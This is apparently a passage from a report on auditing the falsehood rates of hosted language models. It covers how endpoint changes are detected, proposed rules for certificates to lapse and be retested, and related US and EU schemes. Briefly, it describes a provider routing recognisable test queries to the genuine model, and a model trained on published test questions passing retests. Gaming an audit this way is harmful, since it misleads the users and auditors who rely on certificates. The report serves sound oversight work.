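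Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The faults also differed between providers. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither platform. An audit of Anthropic's own API during those weeks would have been a poor guide to how the same models behaved on the other platforms.

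Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 a year at Fireworks, which hosts open models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, but an endpoint for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did change. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability.

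Nobody outside the providers knows what changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A host might have switched to a quantized copy, whose weights use fewer bits, or changed only its software. The study didn't measure whether any answers became less accurate.

OpenAI's system fingerprint, an identifier for the serving configuration, is of little use for a certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for at most 18.8% of requests. Even dated versions varied this way. OpenAI has also deprecated the field, and its newer API doesn't include it.

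These fingerprints probably reflect many changes that hardly affect the output. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 129 fingerprints, yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in that version between June and December 2025. The periods differ, so the model could have become less stable in between. But if every new fingerprint ended a certificate, no certificate for these models would last more than a few requests.

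### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

Outsiders can test for changes by comparing an endpoint's output now with its output at the time of the audit. Some variation is normal, so they need to check whether the two sets of output differ by more than chance. An early test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin compares the text of whole answers. Chauvin and colleagues ran a version of it with 25 prompts and ten 50-token answers to each prompt.

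Their own method, log probability tracking, needs much less output. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. It averages the log probabilities over ten requests from each period and measures how much the averages differ. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large a difference chance would produce.

They tested both methods, and a third that used 100 algebra questions, on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations included extra training, added noise and removed weights. They summarised accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs below are for hourly tests over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

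| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao, Liang and Guestrin | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of a model's weights were removed, while Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test needed half of them removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of extra training. The AUC combines performance at many thresholds, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many changes a test would miss at a given rate of false alarms.

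Log probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for inputs on which two tokens are almost equally probable. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change in the model can settle which of the two it outputs. Their method sends random inputs three times each, keeps those that produce more than one answer, and later checks whether the mixture of answers has changed. On most of the commercial endpoints they tested, finding enough such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report accuracy comparable to that of log probability methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best test that uses only the output text.

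For an open-weight model, an auditor can also compare the endpoint with a copy of the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, and a version of it with 4-bit weights. Its test had consistently higher statistical power than earlier ones, including when the provider sent only some requests to the 4-bit version. A dishonest provider could still recognise unusual test queries and route them to the genuine model, so test queries should look like ordinary ones.

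Providers could offer stronger evidence through cryptographic attestation. The model would run in a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that any change would then show up in the record. But the method needs the provider's cooperation and large-scale hardware support, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

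None of these tests measures falsehoods. Extra training could change the response to "x" without changing any fact the model states, so a detected change is a reason to retest the falsehood rate but doesn't prove that it has risen. An outdated search index could also cause new falsehoods without affecting that response.

### Rules for lapse and retest

A workable set of rules could look like this:

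1. The certificate ends when a fixed setting changes. A new model version, provider or system prompt needs a new audit, although the auditor can save money by reusing prompts that have remained private.
2. The auditor suspends the certificate if a test detects a change in the endpoint or the provider reports a serving fault. The auditor then runs the same prompts again, using a non-inferiority test to check for an increase, and restores the certificate only if the new upper bound is also below the limit.
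3. The provider has to report faults that it discovers later. The auditor adds the affected dates to the certificate, so that users know when its claim may not have held.
4. A failed retest ends the certificate. The next attempt requires new prompts and a waiting period, because otherwise the developer could keep retesting until chance produced a pass.
5. Every certificate has an expiry date, even if nobody detects a change.

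The second rule needs a strict threshold, because hourly tests at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. An auditor could use a similar threshold and repeat the test before suspending a certificate.

Their results also help set the expiry date. If changes occur at random at the average rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint has a 19% chance of changing within three months, 35% within six months and 58% within a year. Three months is therefore a reasonable term for a certificate without monitoring, and a year for one with frequent tests of the endpoint. A product with live search should have the shorter term even with frequent tests, because tests of the model don't detect changes in the pages it retrieves.

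A provider's good record doesn't justify a much longer term. Chauvin and colleagues observed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years without detecting a change. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6.9, or 0.43, changes per endpoint per year. That bound may be too low, because the endpoints share a provider and may change together.

### Existing schemes and legal duties

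As of October 2026, no public scheme appears to certify that a model's falsehood rate is below a stated limit. Two American programmes come close. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys products and services for federal agencies. The clause would let the government test AI systems for "truthfulness", among other things, but the article mentions no maximum falsehood rate. The agency didn't answer questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the results.

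The other programme is NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it tests models on data that developers can't use for training, and initially covers models that process both images and text. Participants receive performance measurements, not certificates. Keeping test data private would also suit repeated truthfulness audits, since a model trained on published questions could pass a retest without being more truthful in general.

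The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document details such as architecture, training and data governance. Ristea and Mavroudis add that models classed as posing systemic risk also need risk assessments and continuing audits. For those models, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics, but it doesn't list individual settings such as temperature or the system prompt.

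The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is stricter about method. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer can hardly make an evaluation reproducible without recording the model version, prompts and sampling settings. But the duty applies to the developer's own evaluations of systemic risks, and a falsehood rate on a ministry's everyday questions may not count as such a risk. An auditor who needs the numerical precision, the full system prompt or notice of later changes should therefore secure them by contract before the audit starts.
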